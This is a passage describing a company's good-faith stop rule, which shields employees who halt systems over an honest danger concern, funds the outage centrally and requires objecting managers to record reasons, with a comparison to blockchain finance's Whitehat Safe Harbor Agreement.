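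The rule also protects anyone who orders a stop in good faith, meaning that they honestly believed there was a danger and wrote a sentence explaining why. It does not protect anyone who knowingly raises a false alarm. The company may not discipline the person, cut their bonus or mention a false stop in their appraisal, and it pays their legal costs if a customer sues. A central budget covers the cost of the outage so that the engineer's team doesn't resent the stop. Blockchain finance's Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement similarly gives legal protection to outsiders who help in good faith during an attack. A manager who objects to a stop must also record a reason, so that a later review can examine the objection as closely as the stop.
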